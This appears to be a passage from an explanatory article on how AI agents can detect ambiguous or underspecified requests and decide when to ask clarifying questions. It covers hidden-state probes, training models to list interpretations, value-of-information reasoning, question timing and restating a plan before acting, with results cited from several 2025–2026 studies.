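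The design of a test can also favour probes in less obvious ways. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two approaches on true and false answers to the same questions. The sampling method scored poorly because of this setup. It measured only the model's uncertainty about the question, which is the same for both answers, while the probe could read the activations for each answer.

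A fair comparison would match the requests for length and give every method the same labelled examples. It should also report the false alarm rate at a fixed sensitivity, because an average score gives little indication of how many users would see a needless warning.

### Listing the possible readings

A user can't tell from an alarm what might be wrong. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list possible interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. One request to a film database was "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading requires a different query.

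They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with one reward for ambiguous requests and another for clear ones. If A is the set of correct answers, P is the set of answers the model gives, and matches is the number of answers in both, the rewards are

ambiguous request: matches / |A|

clear request: matches / |P|.

The first encourages the model to cover every reading, and the second discourages it from inventing extra ones. The training data needs only the correct answers, without descriptions of the readings. (For conversational questions, matches can be partial, based on shared words.)

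On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74% of the time, compared with 4% for the same model with only a prompt and 18% for a prompted model with 235 billion parameters. On a different set of databases it had never seen, the trained model found every answer for 49% of requests, compared with 9% for ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Three people also checked whether each stated interpretation explained the answer beside it, and about 90% of their judgements were positive.

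The drawback is that the trained model lists unnecessary alternatives. On clear questions in a conversation, its list included the right answer 91% of the time, but only 41% of the answers it listed were right, so it must have given about two answers to a typical question that needed one. A reader can easily skip extra answers in a chat, but an agent that has to act can't carry out every item on the list.

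Saparina and Lapata also found that sampling a model repeatedly does not recover the readings it can learn to list. If that holds generally, agreement between samples is weak evidence that a request is clear.

### When a question is worth its cost

The threshold for an alarm should depend on what happens next. If p is the probability of a misreading, L is what the misreading would cost, and c is the cost of a question that would prevent it, asking is worthwhile when

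p × L > c.

Whether an alarm justifies a question depends on how long a mistake would take to fix. In the worked example, an alarm from the probe means that p, the probability of a mistake, is about 0.32. Suppose answering a question takes the teacher one minute. If the model is about to email the register to every parent, a mistake would take ten minutes to fix. Acting without asking would then take up 3.2 minutes of the teacher's time on average, so the model should ask. If the list will only appear on the teacher's screen, the teacher can fix a mistake in a minute by replying "by surname, please". The average falls to 0.32 minutes, so the model should just sort the names and let the teacher correct it if necessary.

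In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a method called REVOIR, which doesn't use activations. A language model proposes several things the user might want and judges how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to each candidate question and estimates how much that reply would improve the final result. The agent asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

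On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as avoiding dairy, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, while every other method ended up with more. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think didn't have a similar benefit. Above a low thinking setting, they asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra effort to polish their answers.

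Training can build the same judgement into a model. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent twice from the same point, once with a question and once without, and trained it on the difference in results. In their example, two flights on the same airline land at different times. Asking about the traveller's deadline would help to choose between them, while asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but wouldn't help with the choice. Their version of Qwen3-4B had the best average score in all ten test settings, and on travel planning it beat the best competing method by 13 percentage points.

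The user also has to be able to answer the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software bug reports, which lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask for useful details that the person reporting the bug was likely to know. That person usually wouldn't know the internal state of a cache, for example. With the answers, the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks, the same as when GPT-5 wrote the questions, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

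An agent shouldn't ask the user for information it can find itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) examined 19,022 steps in a benchmark for agents and found that 89% of the missing information was available from the agent's surroundings, while 11% had to come from the user. For example, the agent can probably find the new head's email address in the school directory, but it has to ask the teacher whether to order names by surname. If a probe detects only that something is missing, the agent can't tell from it whether to look the information up or ask the user.

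### Asking early enough

A correct warning can still come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a detail from agents' instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the task. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeded, for a set of tool-use tasks.

| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
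|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

If the goal is missing, the agent hasn't been told what to produce, so it may well start on the wrong task. A missing input, such as an unnamed data source, is closer to an underspecified request. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through repaired almost all the damage, but most of that benefit was gone by 30%. The benefit of supplying a missing input faded more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some inputs themselves. Each group had at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

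On their own, models asked much later than this in simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and the first came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the table is a fair guide, most questions about goals came after the answer had lost much of its value.

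### What a probe could add

A probe on the last token of the request gives its score before the agent has done anything, which is one of the better arguments for using one. Zavattari and colleagues used a probe this way in their gate to stop needless questions. Sampling needs several complete answers first, which means hours of work if each answer takes an agent an hour. A probe typically needs only one pass through the model (*From Signals to Transfer*, 2026). Many of the probes that Stacey and colleagues tested can't give an early score, because they read activations from the finished answer.

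A probe may also help when the answer doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one part of a system passes a definite answer to the next without the uncertainty behind it. Probes could recover some of that uncertainty from the hidden states. They were trained on labels from semantic entropy, so in effect they learned to predict how much the model's answers would differ in meaning if it were sampled repeatedly.

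Ordinary checks on the output can easily miss this problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removing details from research questions made the agents' reports less useful to the person asking, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. A reviewer who checked only the sources would have found little wrong with a report that answered a different question. The study based the omissions on 176 real cases in which junior researchers added something when rewording a question. In 45% of those cases, the first version lacked the scope, such as a period or a place.

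No probe can confirm what the user wants. A short restatement before the model acts, such as "I'll sort these by first name, so Adam Young comes first", lets the teacher spot the mistake immediately. This works whether or not the model was certain, and nobody needs to have anticipated that the teacher might want surname order.

The restatement has to include the detail that separates the two readings. The teacher would approve "I'll put these in alphabetical order" whether the model was going to sort by first name or by surname. The example of Adam Young also helps because a model might say "by surname" and then sort by first name. The teacher can compare the name the model said would come first with the actual list.

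People may stop reading restatements if they see one for every request, so a probe's score could determine when to show them. In the worked example, 140 of 1,000 requests would get one. Of those 140 users, 45 could correct a misreading, and the other 95 would spend a few seconds reading a restatement they didn't need. The probe would miss another 5 misreadings. Before an irreversible action such as emailing every parent, it would be safer to show the restatement whatever the score.
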